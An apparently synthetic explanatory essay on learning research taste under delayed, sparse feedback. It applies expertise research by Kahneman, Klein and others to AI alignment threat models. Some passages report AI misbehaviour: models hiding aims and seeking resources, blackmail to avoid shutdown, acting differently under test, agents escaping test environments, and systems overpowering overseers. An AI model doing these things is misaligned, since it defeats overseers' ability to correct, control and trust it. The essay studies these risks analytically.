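# Whether research intuition can be learned in fields with slow, sparse feedback

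## What research intuition is, and which outcomes alignment researchers cannot see

Research intuition, which most researchers call research taste, is the judgement a researcher uses to choose problems, pick experiments and interpret findings before anyone knows the results. Every science depends on it, since there are always more ideas than people to try them. People mostly acquire it by making choices and seeing how they turn out, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the expert has had good feedback of this kind. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers get this feedback on some of their judgements but not on others, including those about which dangers from future systems are real. Those judgements determine what work is worth doing.

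A researcher in her first month in the field might have to choose between two projects. The first is about misaligned personas. Developers pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they want, and these rewards might accidentally bring out a character with bad aims. In the second project, she would train a small model to run a simulated business over a long stretch of simulated time and check whether it learns to hoard resources and hide its aims from its trainers. Training on long tasks may reward a model for seeking money and influence, because they help with almost any long-term goal.

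Both worries appear in Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. In early 2024, Hubinger had put the chance that misaligned personas would be catastrophic at 10–15%, and the chance for long-horizon reinforcement learning at 20–25%. In his view, by late 2025 developers had seen misaligned personas in real models, though only in forms that were easy to spot, and had barely seen the long-horizon problem because they did little such training. So the persona project should produce results sooner, but the business project addresses the danger that worries Hubinger more. If his odds are right, she should probably lean towards the business project. But they are one expert's intuition, and she has no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

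Each of these accounts is a threat model, meaning a specific description of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. Threat modelling is now a fairly ordinary part of risk management. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, highlighted it from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that the UK government commissioned, along with capability evaluations and incident reporting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how it works for misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with an AI system. Researchers identify the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each, work out which model capabilities each pathway needs, and then test models for those capabilities. A mistake in the threat model is hard to notice later, because a team can test well for the wrong capability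 and be reassured by the results.

Ground truth is the actual outcome that a judgement can be scored against, such as whether the patient had the disease or whether the bridge held. Onboarding is the period in which a programme, a laboratory or a mentor gets a newcomer ready to do useful research. It usually lasts months, which is short compared with most of the delays below.

### Three levels of taste

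In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah defined taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Others use the word for every open-ended decision in a project, even whether to spend an afternoon investigating an odd data point. The broad definition is more helpful here, provided the decisions are grouped by how soon researchers get feedback on them.

| Level | What the researcher judges | Typical delay | Resolved cases a year |
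|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical taste | Which experiment to run next; how to read a result | Hours to days | Perhaps 100 to 200 |
| Project taste | Which research project will succeed | Months to years | A few |
| Threat-model taste | Which accounts of serious harm are correct and worth working on | Years, possibly never | None so far for the final outcome |

The tactical figure is a rough estimate for someone who settles one such question every working day or two. The project figure comes from Olah, who says that testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year.

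One decision can involve all three levels. The newcomer who picks the business simulation is betting that long-horizon training is dangerous, that a small simulation can teach her something about it, and that her first training run has sensible settings. She will know within a week whether the settings were sensible. But a series of good tactical decisions feels like evidence of good judgement in general, so she may become just as confident about questions on which nobody has ever scored her.

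### Four defects of feedback

Delay is the most familiar problem with feedback. Hubinger and his coauthors first wrote about the long-horizon threat model in 2019, and in late 2025 he still thought the field had yet to encounter it in any meaningful way, so six years had not shown whether they were right. By the time a researcher learns whether a guess was correct, she may have changed her mind for other reasons and forgotten why she made it.

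Sparsity is a separate problem from delay, since feedback can be prompt but rare. Suppose a researcher can tell good projects from bad ones 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Distinguishing her skill from chance would take about 37 resolved cases, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting her skill. She would reach that number in under two months if she resolved one tactical question per working day, but at three projects a year she would need twelve years, by which time the field will have changed. Learning from cases is different from proving that one has learned, but both depend on the same small number of cases.

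Feedback can also be noisy, because results depend on things other than the quality of the researcher's judgement. A good project can fail because of a bug in the training code, and a poor one can produce a striking graph because the researcher happened to try it on a convenient model. This luck mostly averages out over two hundred cases, but a researcher who has seen only three may reasonably draw the wrong lesson.

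Selection also distorts feedback, though less noticeably. Olah estimated that a researcher who invests in brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries. She sees results only for the ideas she liked, so she can discover that she accepts too many bad projects, but she can't discover that she rejects good ones unless somebody else runs them. The same problem makes a good deal of advice less reliable. Olah quoted the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who recalled that most of his best work had begun as ideas that everybody called useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people tell few stories about ideas that were called useless and turned out to be so.

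### Why threat-model taste has all four

Researchers don't know when they will get feedback on threat models, because the systems those models describe do not exist yet. Shah and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which work on preventing severe harm has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it. People learn a good deal from accidents with most technologies, but an accident severe enough to damage humanity as a whole would come too late to serve as a lesson.

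Cases are also unusually scarce, because there is only one future to observe. Suppose one researcher gives a threat model a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, another gives it 5%, and no catastrophe happens. That outcome favours the lower forecast by 0.95 to 0.75, or only about 1.27 to 1. It would take ten independent outcomes like this to favour it by ten to one. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by five to one, but by then nobody could make much use of the information.

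The available evidence comes from present models and is noisy. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes one source of this noise. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret. His colleagues found that one training dataset was causing much of this test awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, and removed it. The finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that test awareness has a fairly minor effect on the overall scores, but he did not extend that guess to other companies' models.

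Acting on a threat model affects which outcomes researchers see. If they take a danger seriously, develop a defence and then see no disaster, an outside observer can't tell whether the defence worked or there was never any danger. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He believes that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. If he is right, a decade without disaster would be weak evidence about who had judged the original danger well.

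Even once the systems exist, researchers might not be able to assess the outcomes. Hubinger argues that a person can obtain ground truth only while she can check what a model did. At present she can read the transcript of a model's work and decide whether something went wrong. With a system much more capable than its overseers, the actions may be too complex and the faults too subtle for that.

Researchers do sometimes get partial feedback on a threat model. The third entry on Hubinger's list in early 2024 was the worry that pre-training alone would produce a coherent misaligned model, to which he gave a 5–10% chance. He and his coauthors had argued in early 2023 that training a model purely to predict text should yield a predictor without goals of its own. Models then grew a great deal and, as far as he could see, stayed predictors, so he cut the figure to 1–5%. This is the kind of learning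 one would hope for, but he was judging his own forecast, on the threat he had always thought least likely, and he allows that the pattern could still break.

### Whether present systems give feedback about future ones

How far the problem can be reduced depends on how much anyone can learn about future systems from existing ones, and alignment researchers disagree about this.

Optimists argue that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Engineers build it, measure what goes wrong, fix it and measure again, and alignment researchers can do the same with present models. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to experiment on and worked largely from theory, much of which optimists think has aged badly. Researchers can also deliberately produce some of the feared problems, such as reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the way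 its trainers score it, and measure whether a remedy works. And they can favour methods whose assumptions can be tested today. For example, if a safety method requires people to understand a model's internals, researchers can check now whether people understand the internals of a harmless model.

Leike has some of the best evidence for this side. His team mainly measures alignment by automated auditing. One AI system puts the model under test into a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another judges the transcript. On this measure, the Claude models of September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those of May. Agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, fell to practically zero after fairly simple changes to the training data. Earlier in 2025 Leike had been nervous enough about the trend to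 write an internal memo, which he now says did not age well. So at least one expert has made a threat-model judgement and got an answer of sorts within the year, though it is less clear how firm that answer is. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and he was writing before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

Pessimists doubt that such results carry over. They expect the behaviour of capable systems to change in kind at certain thresholds, and they worry most about the point at which a system could overpower the people overseeing it. A model with no chance of success has little reason to try, so its good behaviour before that point is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. It may also begin to store its plans in outside notes and tools, where methods for reading its internals would miss them. Developers also train away whatever misbehaviour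 they can see, so a model will come to look aligned over time whether or not it is. Optimists reply that researchers could create such a threshold in the laboratory by giving a model an overseer that it could disable once it became clever enough, then watching whether its good behaviour ends abruptly. Pessimists answer that an artificial setting differs from the real one in ways that could matter, and that people may not find the result alarming enough to act on.

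Hubinger stands somewhere between the camps. He considers current models pretty well aligned and thinks the hard versions of the problem are still to come. Among the many lines of work he recommends is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately make misaligned in a known way so that they can check whether their methods detect or cure it. This does restore ground truth, for the organism. Whether the organism resembles the future system closely enough is again a threat-model judgement, so the difficulty has moved back a step. (The step may well be worth having.)

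The camps are closer on the facts than their tone suggests. Leike himself says that alignment is still on "easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the feedback from experiments is evidence of. An experiment that shows a training method suppressing blackmail is good evidence about the method, but much weaker evidence about whether blackmail, or anything like it, is how an AI system would do serious harm.

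Most of the rest depends on progress being continuous. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, so that each generation of models is a fair test bed for the next. They say that a single leap from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human labour would very likely bring some major problem they had not foreseen. But their assumption is about progress relative to these inputs, and it doesn't limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and speed it up enormously, and OpenAI has written that it expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones. In that case, progress could be continuous and still pass through several generations of models in the time a newcomer needs to finish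 one project.

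## Theory: when experience produces sound intuition

A newcomer who spends a year on one project while the models change around her will end it with stronger intuitions. Whether they are better intuitions depends on conditions that psychologists have identified by studying other professions. The standard account is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Kahneman and Klein, who came from rival schools. Klein had spent much of his career encouraging executives to rely on expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed.

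### Firefighters, nurses and clinicians

Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters rapidly spot the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider them at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, which take a strong player about a decade to learn.

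In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of fire companies, who have no time to list options and compare them. Commanders usually thought of only one option, which was enough, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. In what Klein called recognition-primed decision making, the commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind, and a plausible action comes to mind. He then imagines carrying it out in the building in front of him. If it seems to work he goes ahead, if it has a flaw he adjusts it, and if he can't easily adjust it he tries the next most plausible action. Intuition provides the option and deliberate thought checks it. In his course notes *Expertise*, Jason Collins quotes one of Klein's cases, in which a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on an ordinary kitchen fire with strangely little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong,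 without knowing what, and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed as soon as they had left.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could similarly tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers held structured interviews with them about specific incidents and listed the cues they were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a training programme for new nurses.

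Kahneman's school, known as heuristics and biases, goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

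Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them, and felt strongly that he knew how each would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even after learning this, he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

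Kahneman and Klein reconcile the two sets of findings with Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back something stored in the expert's memory, which provides the answer. A nurse recognizes that a baby is ill in much the same way that a child recognizes that an animal is a dog. An impressive officer candidate also brings something back from the assessor's memory, but it has little to do with how the candidate will perform in combat. The mental process feels the same in both cases, so people have to look at the environment to tell them apart.

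### A valid environment and a chance to learn it

Skilled intuition first requires an environment with valid cues, meaning cues with a stable relationship to what happens next. Someone must be able to specify these cues in principle, even if the expert can't. A burning building very likely gives early signs that it will collapse. But probably no public information predicts whether a particular stock will rise, since traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same class as stock picking, largely because Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at them than newspaper readers. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

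A valid environment can still be highly uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game because, although a good player can make the right bet and lose the hand, the right bets pay off more often and the odds are the same next week. An uncertain future therefore doesn't rule out good judgement about advanced AI, which depends on whether anything people can observe now has a stable relationship with what will happen.

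Whether experience produces sound intuition can depend on exactly what the expert is asked to judge. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out that a financial analyst can be good at estimating what a company's stock should be worth, because earnings and market conditions are informative about that. The same analyst cannot learn to predict reliably how the stock's price will change.

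The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which takes prolonged practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Experienced fire commanders have seen many fires, and have imagined and discussed many more. But a commander might face a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding on the structural supports has unexpectedly failed. Valid cues may well exist, since steel still weakens in a regular way as it heats, but the commander has never had a chance to learn them.

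Meeting both conditions makes skill possible but doesn't guarantee it. Talent also matters, and people can fail to learn from the feedback they get. Collins mentions an experiment in which 72 MBA students played 20 rounds of a bidding problem and saw the result each time, but only five worked out the best bid.

### What limits a judge's accuracy

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a person as seeing the world through a lens made of cues. Later researchers turned this lens model into an equation. They take a set of cases and fit two linear formulas, one that predicts the outcomes from the cues and another that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. Then:

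*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the outcomes. It measures environmental validity.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the person's actual judgements. It measures how consistently she uses the cues.
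- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if she picks up something real that the linear formulas miss.

*C* is usually small, so accuracy depends mostly on the first part of the equation. Suppose a reviewer of research proposals has a *G* and an *R*ₛ of 0.8 each. If *R*ₑ is 0.9, her judgements correlate with the outcomes at about 0.58. If *R*ₑ is 0.2, the correlation falls to about 0.13, and even perfect weights and perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.2. Larrick and Feiler therefore treat *R*ₑ as a limit on how well anyone can do. Training can improve how a person weighs the cues and how consistently she applies them, but raising *R*ₑ requires discovering better cues.

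Consistency matters more than one might expect. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He had test profiles for 861 patients whose category was known from an independent source. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, then tested both the clinician and the formula on new cases. Although the formula was based only on the clinician's judgements, it was almost always more accurate than the clinician because it applied the same rule to every case.

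In fields without ground truth, a person can still become more consistent before she learns any outcomes. For example, a newcomer could write down her criteria for a good project and apply them the same way to every proposal. But consistency helps only if the criteria are roughly right, and checking them requires outcomes. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer, who can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars with no connection to what happens.

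### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Experience can mislead people as well as fail to teach them. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where people get accurate and timely feedback and their intuitions improve, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading and people can become confident in quite inaccurate responses. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, so more years on the ward would only have made him more confident in his intuition.

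Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, call an environment kind if the information in the setting where a person learns matches the information in the setting where she applies the lesson, and wicked if it doesn't. They add that many errors occur because people unknowingly assume a match. The disagreement between optimists and pessimists about present AI systems is largely about this match, since even fast and correct feedback on today's models would be wicked if later models behave differently.

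Selective feedback can mislead even when the two settings match. In 1978 Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of how people learn to trust judgement that has little or no validity, and they summarise the model in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). An employer, for example, never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done. Her apparent success then depends on her judgement, but also on how many applicants were good to begin with, how few she accepted, and whether being hired itself helped them succeed.

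Research proposals work in the same way. The hypothetical research leads in the table below each receive 100 proposals and fund 20.

| Research lead | Would succeed among all 100, without extra help | Succeed among the 20 funded | Success rate she sees | Would succeed among the 80 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, easy field | 60 | 12 | 60% | 48 (60%) |
| No skill, easy field, extra help for funded projects | 60 | 16 | 80% | 48 (60%) |
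| Real skill, hard field | 20 | 8 | 40% | 12 (15%) |

The first two leads choose proposals no better than chance. The second gives her chosen projects the best engineers and the most computing time, which rescues half of the eight that would otherwise have failed, and she concludes that four out of five of her picks are winners. Only the third lead has any judgement, since the proposals she funds are more than twice as likely to succeed as the ones she turns down. But most of her projects fail, so she will probably be the least confident of the three.

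None of them can see the last column, and running a few rejected proposals would not quite fix this. The second lead would find that her own picks succeed 80% of the time and the rejects 60%, and would mistake the effect of her engineers' help for good taste. She has to give the rejected proposals the same help. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who believes he can spot generous tippers and gives them better service. To find out if he is right, he would have to give bad service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly, which will cost him money if his judgement is good. They doubt that understanding the problem would be enough to make people run the experiment.

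### How many cases it takes to detect skill

In 1969, Amos Tversky and Kahneman conducted the first study in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, on how researchers judge the sample size they need. The participants were sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, but they still chose sample sizes badly when they relied on intuition. Kahneman and Klein recall the study's blunt advice to compute the sample size instead.

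The earlier figure of 37 cases, for telling a researcher who is right 70% of the time from a coin, comes from a formula for yes-or-no questions. If her true accuracy is *p*, the number of resolved cases needed is approximately:

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

The 1.645 sets a pass mark that a pure guesser would reach 5% of the time, and the 0.84 gives the skilled researcher an 80% chance of reaching it. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the top of the fraction is about 1.235 and the bottom is 0.1, so *n* is 12.35 squared, or about 153.

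| True accuracy | Resolved cases | At one per working day | At two per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | About two and a half years | About 308 years |
| 60% | 153 | About seven months | About 76 years |
| 75% | 23 | About a month | Nearly 12 years |

If a researcher's advantage over a coin flip is halved, she needs roughly four times as many cases to distinguish it from luck. Poker players can learn despite the luck in the game because they can play 617 hands in a few days.

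Small samples also produce impressive records by chance. A guesser has a one in eight chance of being right about three projects in a row, so among 40 newcomers with no skill, about five will have a perfect record after three projects. Kahneman and Klein warn that such lucky people are prone to an illusion of skill, and they consider finance a rich source of examples. A mentor who looked only at results would probably mistake these five for the talented ones too.

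The calculation is too pessimistic about learning, because people can learn a skill long before anyone could verify that they have. A child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of examples. The calculation also counts each case only as right or wrong, but a researcher can learn much more from a failed project, for example that the dataset was contaminated, that the effect exists only in small models, or that the work took three times as long as planned. A researcher who writes down ten predictions about intermediate results can get ten scores from one project, though these will overlap and so count as fewer than ten independent cases.

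However, rich detail is easier to misread. Someone who knows thirty facts about each of three projects can explain any pattern of success and failure among them, and the explanation will usually feel convincing.

### Why confidence is no guide

Kahneman and Klein agree that a researcher who can't count enough cases to test her intuition shouldn't go by how sure she feels. An intuition comes to mind as a single answer with no sign of its source, so one that comes from long experience feels the same as one that comes from a crude shortcut. Confidence depends much more on how consistent the available information is than on how good it is, so people tend to be overconfident when their evidence is weak but repetitive. In an interview with McKinsey, the consulting firm, Kahneman said that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident however poorly grounded it is.

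Threat models are particularly prone to this problem because they are stories that run from a training method through a model's motives to a disaster. A skilled writer can make each step lead naturally to the next. Adding a plausible detail makes the story more coherent but less probable. If five colleagues find a threat model convincing because they all read the same essay, a newcomer may count their agreement as five pieces of evidence when it is closer to one.

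Skill also tends to be patchy, even within one job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than they predict hail. Kahneman was especially interested in financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones. Their justified confidence in their short-term judgements makes them overconfident in their long-term ones. In the same way, alignment researchers with good tactical taste can become too sure of their threat models.

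Klein's experts seemed less prone to overconfidence. Engineers, logistics specialists and weather forecasters usually refuse to give opinions outside their own area, perhaps because their professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Klein also stressed that real experts are good at noticing when a situation fits no pattern they know, as the lieutenant did in the kitchen fire. This ability is easier to trust than general confidence because the expert is comparing the situation with many normal cases. So when an experienced researcher says a result looks odd, it is probably worth an afternoon's investigation, but she has no comparable set of cases to support her feeling that a certain threat model is correct.

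### Applying the conditions to research taste

Tactical taste meets both conditions fairly well. Code and training runs behave regularly enough for a strange loss curve to be informative, and feedback is fast and plentiful. The main danger is selective checking. If a researcher looks for bugs when a result disappoints her and stops when it pleases her, some of her apparent successes will come from bugs, and each will strengthen the intuition that led to it. Some cues will also become unreliable as models change.

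Project taste is harder to judge. There are probably valid cues, such as whether a proposal has a quick way to fail or whether its author has done similar work before, but they may be weak. Researchers have little opportunity to learn them, because they see only a few cases a year, get no results from rejected projects and give favoured ones plenty of help. Kahneman and Klein differ about decisions of this sort. In the McKinsey interview, Klein said that major business decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more wary of intuition about any problem that is close to unique. The sample-size calculation supports Kahneman's caution when people rely only on their own record, but Klein's position is more plausible for someone who can also draw on other people's cases.

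Threat-model taste clearly fails the second condition, since no one has yet seen the final outcome of even one case. Whether it also fails the first is important but unknown. It could be like the skyscraper fire, a regular process with warning signs that nobody has had the chance to learn, or like the history of the twentieth century, where no signs available in advance would have been enough to predict what happened.

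If no valid cues exist, training is useless and probably harmful, because it adds confidence without accuracy. It then makes sense to rely less on anyone's judgement, for example by spreading researchers over several threat models or favouring work that would help under most of them. Another option is to replace the question with a more predictable one, as when an analyst values a company instead of predicting its share price. Whether misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, for instance, depends on elections, wars and corporate decisions as well as on machine learning. A narrower question, such as whether training on long tasks makes models more likely to hide their aims, has a better chance of having an answer that follows regular patterns.

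If valid cues exist but people can't learn them from their own experience, much more can be done. Larrick and Feiler emphasise collective learning, in which a group accumulates knowledge that no member could safely or quickly acquire alone. People can learn which mushrooms are poisonous without eating them, and medical students study the results of thousands of past cases before they treat anyone. The neonatal nurses' training programme is another example, since new nurses could learn in a course what their seniors had learned over years on the ward.

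When cues are real but weak, statistical formulas are a better guide than intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat human judges in about half, lost in eight and tied in the rest. They think people do badly in such settings because weak cues are hard to notice and apply consistently. But a formula needs a measurable outcome and many similar cases, which researchers could collect for projects but not yet for catastrophes.

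Collective learning faces the same obstacle, because someone in the group must have seen the outcomes. Doctors taught bloodletting for centuries, as Larrick and Feiler note, and each generation learned it from respected experts. Interviewers could question senior alignment researchers as they did the nurses, and would no doubt get a detailed list of the cues the researchers use to judge threat models. But the nurses' hunches could be checked against a blood test within days.

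## Laboratory experiments on delayed, partial and missing feedback

The nurses could learn from blood tests that took days, but nobody can rerun their careers with a slower test to see how much of their skill they would still have developed. Psychologists can run similar experiments on a much smaller scale in the laboratory, where they control how well the cues predict the outcome, how long learners wait to find out the outcome, and which outcomes they never find out.

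### Learning from noisy cues

The standard task is called multiple-cue probability learning. On each trial, a participant sees the values of several cues, predicts an outcome and then sees the actual outcome. The cues might be the age and temperature of a machine part, and the outcome how soon it fails. The experimenter generates the outcomes from a formula plus random noise, so even someone who knew the formula would often be wrong. Kenneth Hammond's students in the United States and Mats Björkman's in Sweden made this into a large research programme in the 1960s and 1970s, according to James Holzworth's bibliography *Cue Probability Learning*. The experiments are fairly small. In *The influence of cue redundancy upon the human inference process* (Naylor and Schenck, 1968), nine groups of ten people did 200 trials each.

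Noise makes the task harder even for a perfect statistician who remembers every case. Using the same test as before, she needs eight or nine cases to detect a correlation of 0.8 between a cue and the outcome, about 24 for a correlation of 0.5, and about 153 for 0.2.

People do worse than this. Berndt Brehmer's 1980 article, *In one word: Not from experience*, argued that people don't learn such tasks from experience because they treat them as puzzles with an exact solution. They guess a rule and drop it when it fails, but in a noisy environment the correct rule also fails regularly. So they keep changing rules, and their judgements become less consistent as the noise rises.

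Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1980), in *Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks*, described the cues and outcomes as things that participants themselves considered only loosely related. This didn't change the participants' general approach, which suggests that the approach wasn't just a reaction to an artificial task in which numbers on a card look like a puzzle.

This means noise lowers accuracy in two ways in the lens-model equation. Suppose a reviewer weighs the cues well (*G* = 0.9) and applies them consistently (*R*ₛ = 0.9) in a field where the cues predict outcomes well (*R*ₑ = 0.9). Her judgements correlate with the outcomes at about 0.73. If *R*ₑ falls to 0.5 and she judges as before, the correlation falls to about 0.41. If her failures also make her less consistent, lowering *R*ₛ to 0.6, it falls to 0.27. She could avoid the second loss by sticking to her rule, but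 she would need a reason to trust it when its predictions were often wrong.

### Being told how the cues work

Such a reason can come from cognitive feedback, which is information about how the cues relate to the outcomes and to the learner's own judgements. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the experiments on it in 1989. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, describe the three components that the review separated. For someone who rates research proposals, they would look like this:

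| Component | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task information | How the cues relate to the outcomes | "Proposals with a quick way to fail succeed somewhat more often; length makes no difference." |
| Cognitive information | How the person uses the cues | "You give most weight to how exciting the idea sounds." |
| Functional validity information | How well the person's judgements match the task | "Your ratings correlate with the outcomes at 0.2." |

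The review pointed to task information as the component that improves performance. This makes sense, because someone who learns only that her ratings are poor still has to find out what to do instead.

Task information can replace many trials because someone else has already done them. On her own, a newcomer would need about 153 cases to detect a cue that correlates with success at 0.2, which would take about 50 years at three projects a year. If someone tells her the correlation, she can use the cue immediately. She also knows how often to expect it to fail, so she has less reason to abandon it after one disappointment.

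Task information probably helps newcomers most. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Residents did better if they first read a list of the features in the picture, presumably because they would otherwise have overlooked some. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, which seems to have disrupted a routine that already drew their attention to the right places. Larrick and Feiler also note that experts often can't describe how they make decisions, so even a mentor with excellent judgement may give a poor account of the cues she uses.

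Experimenters know the task information because they wrote the formula, but researchers outside the laboratory have to get it from past cases, which they don't yet have for threat models. The standard task also makes learning easier than it is in real life, because experimenters tell participants which cues to look at. Klayman (1988), in *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, argued that finding new cues is an important part of learning from experience and that earlier experiments had mostly left it out. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has hidden aims has to work out which cues matter.

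### Delays of a few seconds

In the best-known experiments on delayed feedback, participants sort pictures into categories. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared two versions of this task, using patches of stripes that varied in width and tilt. In the rule-based version, participants could state the rule in words, such as "wide stripes belong in category A". In the information-integration version, the categories depended on a combination of width and tilt that is very hard to describe, so participants had to develop something more like a feel for them.

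*A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) describes a category-learning experiment in which some participants heard whether they were right half a second after each answer, and others waited 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds while a different striped patch filled the screen. In the rule-based task, the delay had no effect on accuracy. In the other task, people with prompt feedback improved over four blocks of 80 trials, but those with delayed feedback showed no sign of learning. Many of them fell back on simple rules that didn't fit the categories. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* reviews later experiments of this kind and reports that virtually all participants did the same when feedback was late.

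Maddox and Ashby think the brain has two learning systems. One tests rules that a person can state, and holds them in working memory until feedback arrives. The other gradually strengthens the connection between a kind of picture and a response. In Valentin and colleagues' model of this second system, seeing a picture starts a chemical process that lasts a few seconds in the connections involved. Positive feedback releases dopamine, which strengthens a connection only if it arrives during that process. The model reproduces a finding that learning is better when feedback is delayed by half a second than when it is immediate or delayed by a full second, though Valentin and colleagues set one of the model's parameters to get this result.

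A related experiment is closer to how researchers get feedback. In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues held back the results until the end of each block of trials, then gave all the successes followed by all the failures. Participants could tell how many trials they had got right and wrong, but not which. Deferring feedback this way eliminated learning in the information-integration task and left rule-based learning intact. A research lead who learns at the end of the year that two of her six bets paid off at least knows which two, but she often can't tell which of her many decisions within them was responsible.

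### How well the delay results hold up

Other psychologists have reproduced the main results but doubt the explanation. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, first repeated the experiment with four categories and a five-second delay. Among people who had to learn by feel, 16 of the 32 with delayed feedback did no better than chance, compared with 4 of the 30 with prompt feedback. The delay may also have hurt learning in the rule-based task, where 10 of 34 people failed with it and 4 of 34 without it. Dunn, Newell and Kalish then replaced the striped patch shown during the wait with a fixed cross-hatch pattern, and the harm from delay largely disappeared.

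If the chemical process runs out after a few seconds, the picture on the screen during the wait shouldn't matter. Dunn and colleagues think the striped patch made people forget exactly what they had just judged, so they could no longer connect the feedback to it. Valentin and colleagues reply that the cross-hatch only halved the loss of accuracy, and that it may have let people memorise the pictures deliberately. A Chinese experiment on feedback delay and mask type, *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响*, supports Dunn and colleagues. It found that a three-second delay impaired learning when a striped patch filled the wait, but not when the screen was black.

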